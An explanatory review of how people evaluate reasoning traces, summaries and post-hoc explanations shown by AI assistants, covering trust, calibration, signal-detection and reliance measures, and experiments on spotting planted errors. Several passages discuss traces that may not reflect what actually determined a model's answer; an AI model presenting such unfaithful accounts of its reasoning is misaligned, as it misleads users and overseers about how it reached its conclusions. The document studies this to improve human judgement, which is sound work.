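# How People Judge the Reasoning Steps That AI Systems Show Them

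## What users are shown, and what it means to trust it well

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers adopted the practice because it improves answers to hard problems. Assistants increasingly show users some version of those steps, and people read them to decide whether to believe the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that chain-of-thought prompting, in which someone asks a model to work step by step, began as a way to raise a model's scores and now also serves as explanation. Whether it explains well depends on readers as much as on models, so it matters what people notice in the steps, what they miss, and whether they trust the answers that deserve it.

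### Four ways to present one answer

Suppose a coat costs €36 after a 10 per cent discount, and a shopper asks an assistant what it cost before. The right answer is €40. The assistant could present this answer in any of the following forms.

| Form | What the shopper sees |
|---|---|
| Answer only | €40. |
| Reasoning trace | Ten per cent of 36 is 3.60, so 36 + 3.60 = 39.60. Check: 10 per cent off 39.60 leaves 35.64, not 36. The discount applies to the old price, so 36 is 90 per cent of it. 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40. Answer: €40. |
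| Reasoning summary | Worked back from the sale price, treating €36 as 90 per cent of the original. Answer: €40. |
| Post-hoc explanation | €40. Ten per cent of €40 is €4, and €40 less €4 is the €36 on the tag. |

A reasoning trace is the text of intermediate steps that a model produces before its final answer. The trace above contains a false start and the check that exposed it. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, shown to the user instead. The summary here leaves out the false start. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer, so it played no part in producing the answer. The one in the table proves that €40 is right but doesn't show how the model got there.

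*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used these four forms as conditions in an experiment. The full traces came from DeepSeek R1, an open model that exposes its intermediate text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations. Participants therefore often read an explanation from a different system than the one that had answered the question, which can also happen in commercial products.

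### What the main assistants show in late 2026

Most leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, offer at most a summary of their reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can request a summary, which a separate model writes. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default, and the developer receives an empty field instead. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. On several models, a request to spell out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused.

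Google's practice is similar. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon, return only their final output by default, with "thought summaries" available on request. A summary can be empty if the model did little reasoning.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in the version of June 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, likewise states that the raw reasoning is not available and that developers must request summaries. The hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI's sample summary, about the capital of France, is four sentences in the first person and includes a thought about adding "a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. The answer that follows is a single plain sentence that does not include this addition.

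Full traces come mainly from open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. DeepSeek also returns them through its own hosted service. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, reasoning is on by default for the V4 models, and the service returns the chain of thought in a field beside the answer. OpenAI doesn't return the raw chain of thought from the models it hosts, but its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host that open-weight model to return it unless a request excludes it. Palod and colleagues instead describe gpt-oss as showing users a "commentary" distinct from the actual intermediate tokens, so what users see may depend on who runs the model and how.

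All of these settings control what a software developer receives, and the developer then decides what to show users. The companies' own chat apps are separate products and can show more or less. Palod and colleagues treat summaries as the way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic currently show reasoning to users.

A trace and a summary are easy to confuse on a screen because both appear as steps above an answer. But when a step in a summary looks wrong, the reader cannot tell whether the mistake arose in the reasoning or in the summarising. A summary that omits false starts also leaves the reader with less evidence of how hard the problem was for the model.

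### Trust, reliance and the links between them

Research on misplaced trust in machines is much older than chatbots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, drew on work about autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust requires both conditions. A shopper who already knows the old price of the coat doesn't need to trust the assistant, and one who loses nothing if the figure is wrong is hardly trusting it either.

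Reliance is whether the person then accepts, changes or rejects the output. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. A person forms beliefs about a system from information and experience. Those beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Others had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See object that such definitions mix the effect of trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or confidence in one's own skill.

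Each step in the chain can fail to lead to the next. Beliefs do not determine trust on their own, because people weigh evidence deliberately only some of the time. They also rely on a system's category and reputation, and Lee and See give the largest role to feeling, in particular the emotional response when a system meets or violates expectations. If they are right, a trace laid out like a textbook solution could win trust because it resembles competent work, before the reader has checked any of it.

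Trust alone does not determine whether people intend to rely on automation either. Operators who have more confidence in themselves than in an automatic controller tend to take over by hand, and those with little self-confidence tend to leave the controller on. Effort and perceived risk also affect people's intentions. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they reported preferring the automated aid.

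Lack of time can also keep people from acting on their trust or doubt. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but not have the minute it takes to switch it on. With AI assistants, the opposite case is probably more troubling, as when a student with five minutes left doubts an answer but hands it in anyway.

How people use a system also affects how much they trust it. Someone who never uses a system learns little about how good it is, so their distrust can persist after it improves. High trust may lead people to monitor a system less, and their trust can then keep growing because its occasional faults go unnoticed.

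In studies of displayed reasoning, a rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence about what people will do. For this reason, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured decisions, confidence and trust separately in *Seeing the Reasoning*. After each answer, participants accepted or rejected it, rated their confidence in that decision on a seven-point scale, and gave separate five-point ratings of their trust in the information and in the system as a whole.

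### What makes trust well placed

Lee and See describe cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The corresponding errors with an AI assistant are overreliance (accepting a wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting a correct one).

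Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. Calibration alone is too weak a standard for judging individual answers. If an assistant gets seven questions in ten right and a user is 70 per cent confident in every answer, the match is perfect on average, but the user still cannot pick out the wrong answers. Their review also describes resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Trusting displayed reasoning well requires all three, so that trust is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong.

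Trusting an AI system well requires discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Discrimination is easy to confuse with acceptance bias, a general readiness to call outputs correct whether or not they are. A reader with a strong acceptance bias endorses nearly all the right answers, so the steps appear to help that reader unless someone also counts the wrong answers the reader endorsed.

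The review also separates three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance information covers what a system does and how reliably, process information covers how it operates, and purpose information covers why its designers built it. A person using an assistant for an unfamiliar problem often has little performance information about that problem, because they don't know the right answer. Displayed steps look like process information, and the person sees them when deciding whether to trust the answer. Lee and See expect an operator to trust automation whose algorithms are understandable and "seem capable" of achieving the goal. A language model's steps can give that impression by describing a process clearly and convincingly, even if the description is false.

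### Three questions about the same steps

A reader looking at a trace can ask whether the answer is right, whether each step is valid, and whether the steps report how the model reached the answer. These questions are easy to confuse because a well-worked human solution usually gets the same verdict on all three, but the verdicts can differ.

Sun and colleagues built a case in which a wrong step leads to a right answer. The assistant was asked whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast and correctly answered no. In the flawed version of the reasoning, the assistant placed Miami in California, a West Coast state, then stated that the city is actually on the Atlantic and concluded that it is not on the West Coast. A reader who spots the false step and rejects the answer has read carefully but still relied on the assistant too little. A reader who accepts the answer has made the right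 decision but may not have noticed the contradiction. An experimenter who scores only the decision would rate the second reader higher.

Some researchers ask people to find any mistake in the reasoning as well as judge the answer. Error localisation means pointing to the step that contains the error. A false alarm is a report of an error in a trace that contains none. Lim and colleagues collected such judgements by planting a single known error in otherwise correct traces, since errors that models make on their own are hard to match across conditions.

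Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. In the coat example, the trace validly divides 36 by 0.9 and gets the right answer, 40. But the model might have produced 40 because its training data contained a nearly identical problem, with the division playing no part. The trace would look the same either way. A reader can check the arithmetic, but testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, for instance by changing its input and observing whether the answer and the stated reasons change together. Lim and colleagues accept earlier findings that unfaithful traces occur, so they do not treat the traces in their study as records of the model's internal computation.

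How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants. If the question is the price of one coat, valid steps are enough, because they establish the answer however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the steps cannot establish the answer by themselves, as with a recommendation between two job offers, where the reader may want to know which considerations led to the recommendation. A post-hoc explanation can offer good reasons, but they may not be the ones the model used. Faithful steps can still be bad, but a trace that accurately records a mistake may be more useful to a reader than a polished justification that hides it, provided the reader recognises the mistake.

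### Four views of what shown steps do for the reader

Researchers and developers disagree about the value of showing steps at all. Their views fall roughly into four types, and one person can hold more than one.

- On the checking view, steps give users something to inspect, so users who see them accept more of the right answers and catch more of the wrong ones.
- On the persuasion view, steps mostly make people readier to accept whatever answer comes with them.
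- On the misreport view, the written steps may not reflect what determined the answer, so even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusions about how the model works and when it will fail.
- On the assisted-checking view, steps can support good judgement, but most readers need help to use them, such as a case against the answer set beside the case for it.

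## How calibrated trust is measured

One reader can look well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions, showing its steps each time, and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Two readers, Anna and Ben, accept or reject each answer. Anna accepts 72 of the right answers and 23 of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 54 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones.

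### Accepting and rejecting answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Anna accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 54 and rejects 20. Both make 74 correct decisions, so their accuracy is the same. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 16 used it.

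Four other rates do separate the two readers:

- Acceptance of right answers is the number of right answers accepted, divided by all right answers.
- Acceptance of wrong answers is the number of wrong answers accepted, divided by all wrong answers. This is the rate of overreliance.
- Precision is the number of right answers accepted, divided by all answers accepted.
- The share of accepted answers that are wrong is one minus precision. Palod and colleagues call it "false trust".

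Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns the first two rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of acceptance bias. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of soundness, that right answers make a better impression on average, and that the reader accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

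d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. It is zero for someone who accepts both at the same rate. The criterion, c, is the position of the acceptance threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative for someone who accepts answers readily and positive for someone who is cautious.

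The table gives every measure for both readers. The last two columns show what would happen if Anna and Ben kept the same habits but half of the 100 answers were wrong.

| Measure | Anna, 25 wrong | Ben, 25 wrong | Anna, 50 wrong | Ben, 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 52% | 76% |
| Acceptance of right answers | 96% | 72% | 96% | 72% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 92% | 20% | 92% | 20% |
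| Precision | 75.8% | 91.5% | 51.1% | 78.3% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 24.2% | 8.5% | 48.9% | 21.7% |
| d′ | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| c | −1.58 | 0.13 | −1.58 | 0.13 |

The two acceptance rates stay the same because each uses only right answers or only wrong ones, and so do d′ and c, which are calculated from them. Precision and its complement mix right and wrong answers, so they depend on how often the assistant errs. On the harder set, 21.7 per cent of the answers Ben accepts are wrong, which is nearly as high as Anna's 24.2 per cent on the easier set, although he judges answers far better. Precision is still useful for judging how far to believe an answer that a reader has approved, but researchers can't compare it across studies with different shares of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues made half their answers wrong by design, so their readers probably showed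 higher false trust than they would with a more accurate assistant.

The calculation assumes that readers' habits stay fixed, but real readers might become choosier if they learned that half the answers were wrong. Signal detection theory predicts that such news would change their bias (c) but not their sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this prediction to test language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers told the models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI and checked whether only the bias changed.

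Discrimination scores can mislead when a reader accepts almost everything. If Anna had rejected one more wrong answer, her d′ would have risen from 0.35 to 0.58. If she had accepted all 100 answers, both rates would be 100 per cent and z would be infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people telling AI teammates from human ones. But with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the fix gives a reader who accepts everything a d′ of 0.41, when it should be zero. With 50 of each, it gives zero. This is a good reason to use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even if real assistants are right more than half the time.

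Combined scores can also hide what changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

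### Confidence ratings

A decision to accept or reject does not show how sure the reader was. Suppose Anna and Ben also state, after each decision, the probability that it was correct. Anna has a good idea of her overall record and says 74 per cent every time. Ben says 95 per cent for 66 of his decisions, 60 of which are correct, and 75 per cent for the other 34, 14 of which are correct.

Calibration bias is average confidence minus the share of correct decisions. Anna's is zero. Ben's average confidence is 88.2 per cent and he is correct 74 per cent of the time, so he is overconfident by 14.2 percentage points.

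The Brier score measures how far each stated probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Anna scores 0.192 and Ben 0.177, so Ben does slightly better despite his overconfidence.

Ben's advantage comes from knowing, to some extent, which of his decisions are shaky. The area under the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve isolates this ability. "Type 2" means that people are judging their own decisions. Each point on the curve compares the share of correct decisions above a given confidence cut-off with the share of incorrect ones above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect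 one, with ties counting as half. Ben's 74 correct and 26 incorrect decisions make 1,924 pairs. The correct decision has the higher rating in 1,200 of them, and the two tie in 640, so his area is (1,200 + 320) ÷ 1,924 = 0.79. Anna's is 0.5, the value for guessing, because she gives every decision the same rating.

A person can therefore improve on one measure without improving on another. If Ben lowered every rating by 14.2 points, his bias would vanish and his Brier score would improve to 0.157, but his type-2 area would stay at 0.79 because the order of his ratings would not change. A person can reduce bias knowing only their overall success rate, but raising the area requires information about individual decisions. Anna, who has no bias to remove, would need a new way to spot her mistakes before her area could rise.

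*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes metacognitive accuracy (how closely people's estimates of their performance match their actual performance) from metacognitive sensitivity (whether their confidence separates correct from incorrect judgements). It divides errors in metacognitive accuracy into bias (consistently estimating too high or too low) and random noise.

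The rating scale limits which of these measures a researcher can use. Bias and the Brier score need confidence ratings given as probabilities, but the type-2 area only needs ratings that can be ranked, so it also works with the seven-point ratings that Sun and colleagues collected. However, the type-2 area tends to be higher for people who make better decisions, so it is easiest to interpret when comparing readers of equal accuracy, such as Anna and Ben.

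The confidence of AI models has the same problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal and a 25 per cent error rate. Using that signal to cut the error rate to 5 per cent would mean discarding more than half of the model's valid answers.

### What models know and what readers believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's explanations convey its own confidence to readers. Each of 301 participants in the United States read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

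For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these numbers. The researchers picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

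The team used two measures. Expected calibration error sorts ratings into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

Expected calibration error = Σ (ratings in bin ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

If each of Ben's two ratings had its own bin, his calibration error would be 0.142, the same as his bias, because he is overconfident at both levels. If he were overconfident at one level and underconfident at the other, the two could cancel out in his bias but not in his calibration error. The second measure was an area under the curve, like the type-2 area, but it compared confidence in the model's right and wrong answers instead of the participant's own right and wrong decisions.

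Participants had a larger calibration error than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models. The discrimination gap was also wide:

| Model and questions | Area for the model's confidence | Area for participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

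Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four, and participants' confidence was higher for it about three times in five. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Participants were more confident when the text began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in responses of about nine words that gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. The extra text didn't help them discriminate. The average area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference.

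Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models. This is promising, but it comes from reanalysing existing ratings, not from a new group who saw matched explanations throughout. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose answers themselves, and their choices were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they had reason to doubt.

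The models in this study are several generations old, and participants read post-hoc explanations, so the numbers may not apply to current reasoning traces. The finding on length is still relevant because traces are often much longer than these explanations.

### Taking advice

In many experiments, people answer a question themselves, see the assistant's answer and then give a final one. When the answers are numbers, researchers can compute the weight of advice:

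Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Suppose a shopper first guesses that a discounted coat used to cost €38. The assistant gives the correct price, €40, and the shopper settles on €39. The shopper moved €1 of the €2 between the first guess and the advice, so the weight is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.) If the assistant had wrongly given €50 and the shopper had moved to €44, the weight would be 6 ÷ 12, which is also 0.5. The measure shows how far people move towards advice, so a researcher has to compute it separately for good and bad advice to learn whether people move at the right times.

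For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two separate rates, one for following good advice and one for resisting bad advice:

Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

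Both leave out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues object to plain acceptance rates because people may accept a right answer only because they had already chosen it themselves.

The objection changes the assessment of Ben. Suppose that he and Anna answer all 100 questions before seeing the assistant's answers. Each is right on 45 of the 75 questions that the assistant gets right, and on 20 of the 25 that it gets wrong. On the other 5, they make the same mistake as the assistant. Both accept every answer that matches their own. Ben then accepts 54 right answers, but he had already given 45 of them himself. Of the 30 times when he was wrong and the assistant was right, he switched 9 times, so his relative AI reliance is 30 per cent. He kept all 20 of his right answers when the assistant was wrong, so his relative self-reliance is 100 per cent. He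 is therefore good at resisting bad advice but stubborn about good advice. Anna switched 27 of the 30 times and kept 2 of her 20 right answers, so her rates are 90 per cent and 10 per cent.

The rate of switching to the assistant's answer when it is right has to be read together with the rate of keeping one's own answer when the assistant is wrong. Anna switched in 90 per cent of disagreements when the assistant was right, but she kept her own answer in only 10 per cent when it was wrong. She was therefore equally likely to switch in either case. Whenever the two rates add up to 100 per cent, as hers do, the person is not distinguishing good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) links this to signal detection by counting hits and false alarms only where the person and the AI first disagreed.

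Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. For one group, the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent without highlights and 38.9 per cent with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent without highlights and 69.5 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

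In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw no highlights switched about as often for bad advice (28 per cent) as for good (30 per cent). This suggests that they could barely tell the two apart, although the researchers took the group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the figures were about 31 and 39 per cent, so the highlights may have helped people discriminate somewhat. Even so, people with the AI's help were not significantly more accurate than they had been alone.

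Other explanations have moved the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so people followed more good advice but also more bad advice. Measuring only one rate would have made the examples look either helpful or harmful.

This two-step procedure, which Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of their 22 studies, asks people for a first answer, but people who consult an assistant often don't have one yet. Committing to an answer may make them more critical of the assistant, or more stubborn, than they would otherwise be.

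### Finding errors in the steps

When researchers ask readers to find mistakes in a trace, a hit means reporting an error that is there. Suppose 25 of 100 traces contain one faulty step each. Ben reports an error in 20 of these 25 and correctly identifies the faulty step in 12 of those 20. He also reports an error in 15 of the 75 sound traces.

A participant who reports an error in 20 of 25 flawed traces and 15 of 75 sound ones has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, giving a d′ of 1.68. If he correctly locates the error in 12 of the flawed traces, his localisation rate is 48 per cent of all flawed traces, or 60 per cent of those in which he reported an error. Studies need to state which localisation rate they use.

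A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reader who objects to every trace detects every error. Localisation, which tests whether readers can point to the faulty step, helps to identify lucky detections. Someone who reports an error because a trace feels wrong, or because they dislike its answer, gets credit for detection but will usually point to the wrong step. Scoring localisation takes judgement. If step 3 contains a wrong figure and step 5 repeats it, a reader who points to step 5 has noticed the problem but not its source, and a strict rule counts that as a miss.

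### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires ask people directly about their attitude to a system. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Participants answered all four consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89). This suggests that the statements measure one attitude, but it does not show that the attitude predicts what people do. The statement about best interests, for instance, concerns the AI's purpose more than its ability to spot a fake review.

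In that experiment, average trust was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, but highlights raised the share of good advice that people followed by nine points. Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning summaries raised trust but not performance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports some connection between ratings and behaviour. People who said they relied more on an AI system were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.43), but their ratings explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

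The gap is partly due to when trust is measured. A questionnaire at the end of a session, like the one Schemmer and colleagues used, gives one attitude score per person. Anna and Ben could both give the assistant 5 out of 7, and those scores would not show whether either of them trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones. Sun and colleagues collected ratings after every answer, which allow that comparison.

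## The view that shown steps let users check the answer

Checking a solution can take much less work than finding one. A shopper who can't work out the old price of the discounted coat can still check an assistant's answer by taking 10 per cent off it and comparing the result with the price on the tag.

Steps also show a reader where to look for errors. A reader who doubts an answer can test its steps one at a time instead of solving the problem again, looking up the answer or going by instinct. A step that fails is a reason to reject the answer. It doesn't prove the answer wrong, since a right answer can follow a wrong step, as in the Miami example, but it removes whatever support that step gave.

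### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to a class of hard problems in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long search, but a person can check one by looking at each link.

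Easy checking can make even a poor assistant useful. In an example from Fok and Weld, two people sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, while the AI is right only 10 per cent of the time. If its explanations let both people recognise its right answers, they can accept those and sort the remaining images themselves:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

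0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Each person now does better than either that person or the AI would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. They judged that five did, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Most of the 24 used explanations that marked the features that influenced a model's answer, such as certain words in a hotel review. A reader can learn something about the model from those features but can't use them to settle whether the review is fake.

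Reasoning traces could be of either kind. The steps of an arithmetic solution resemble the drawn path, because a reader can test each one. The steps towards a recommendation between two job offers might all be reasonable without settling which offer is better. Fok and Weld describe a similar difficulty with a maze that has three exits. If the AI names the nearest exit and draws a path to it, the person can confirm that the path is valid but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. An assistant asked for the best option may likewise explain only the one it recommends, which gives the reader little to compare it with.

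Even when a bad step does indicate a wrong answer, a reader who catches it still has to solve the problem from scratch to get the right one.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. They accept an explanation that misdescribes how the AI reached its answer if the reader can use it to confirm the answer. Their argument therefore doesn't favor reasoning traces over other explanations. In the coat example, the two-line post-hoc explanation is easier to check than the trace with its false start.

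### When people bother to check

People don't always check an answer just because they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of a choice, which may not be conscious. A person weighs the effort and benefits of engaging with a task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer, against those of going along with the AI. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as the task itself, it should make little difference. They suggest that this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit.

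The mazes used to test the account had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The simulated AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In an experiment with 340 participants, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). It reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50), which took the most effort to solve alone. The researchers had predicted a reduction in both medium and large mazes, so explanations began to help at a higher difficulty than they expected.

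The form of the explanation also affected how often participants accepted wrong answers. They accepted more when the AI wrote out its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the path. In an exploratory analysis, the written directions did no better than no explanation. Another version turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. A further experiment, with 76 people, estimated how much money explanations were worth to participants. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

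Of these, the written directions are most like a reasoning trace, because the reader must connect each piece of text to the problem. Their failure suggests that having all the steps isn't enough if following them is tedious, although few traces are as tedious as a list of turns. In other respects, the mazes were unusually well suited to checking. They required no special knowledge, and participants practised with feedback first. Every wrong answer also had a visible fault, whereas a language model can reach a wrong answer through steps that all look sound.

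### Finding planted errors in short traces

Lim and colleagues tested checking on text from a language model. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several pieces of information. It answered every problem in six formats:

- The direct format did not ask for steps.
- Plain chain-of-thought used the instruction "let's think step by step".
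- Self-consistency sampled five chains of reasoning and took the majority answer.
- Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan and then carried it out.
- Least-to-Most split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order.
- Buffer of Thoughts adapted a general template taken from earlier solutions.

The researchers kept the 27 of 140 candidate problems for which all six formats gave the right answer. The traces averaged 3.8 steps. For nine of the problems, they also made 42 flawed traces, each with one planted error. Fifty participants each worked on three problems: one tested their grasp of the reasoning's structure, one their ability to find errors, and one their trust. Participants saw each problem in all six formats, in random order.

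The table gives the counts behind the published percentages. The last column shows how many participants chose each format as the most helpful overall. Another five participants saw no difference.

| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step located, when the reader named a step | False alarms | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
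| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Participants noticed at least 92 per cent of the planted errors in every format, which supports the checking view. Success at finding the faulty step varied much more. Lim and colleagues conclude that plain chain-of-thought supports checking best, though more participants preferred Plan-and-Solve.

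The counts support only part of that conclusion. The localisation percentages leave out readers who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". When those readers are included, participants located the error in 21 of 24 flawed traces (87.5 per cent) with plain chain-of-thought and 12 of 24 (50 per cent) with Plan-and-Solve. This is still a large gap, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.01. But six formats allow 15 pairwise comparisons, so a gap this large is more likely to appear by chance than in a study of two formats.

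The two formats differed by only three false alarms, which could easily be chance, and by two preference votes. Participants could tell flawed traces from sound ones about equally well in both. The rates for noticing errors and for false alarms give a d′ of about 2.8 for plain chain-of-thought and 2.6 for Plan-and-Solve. But with Plan-and-Solve, participants had more trouble saying where the flaw was.

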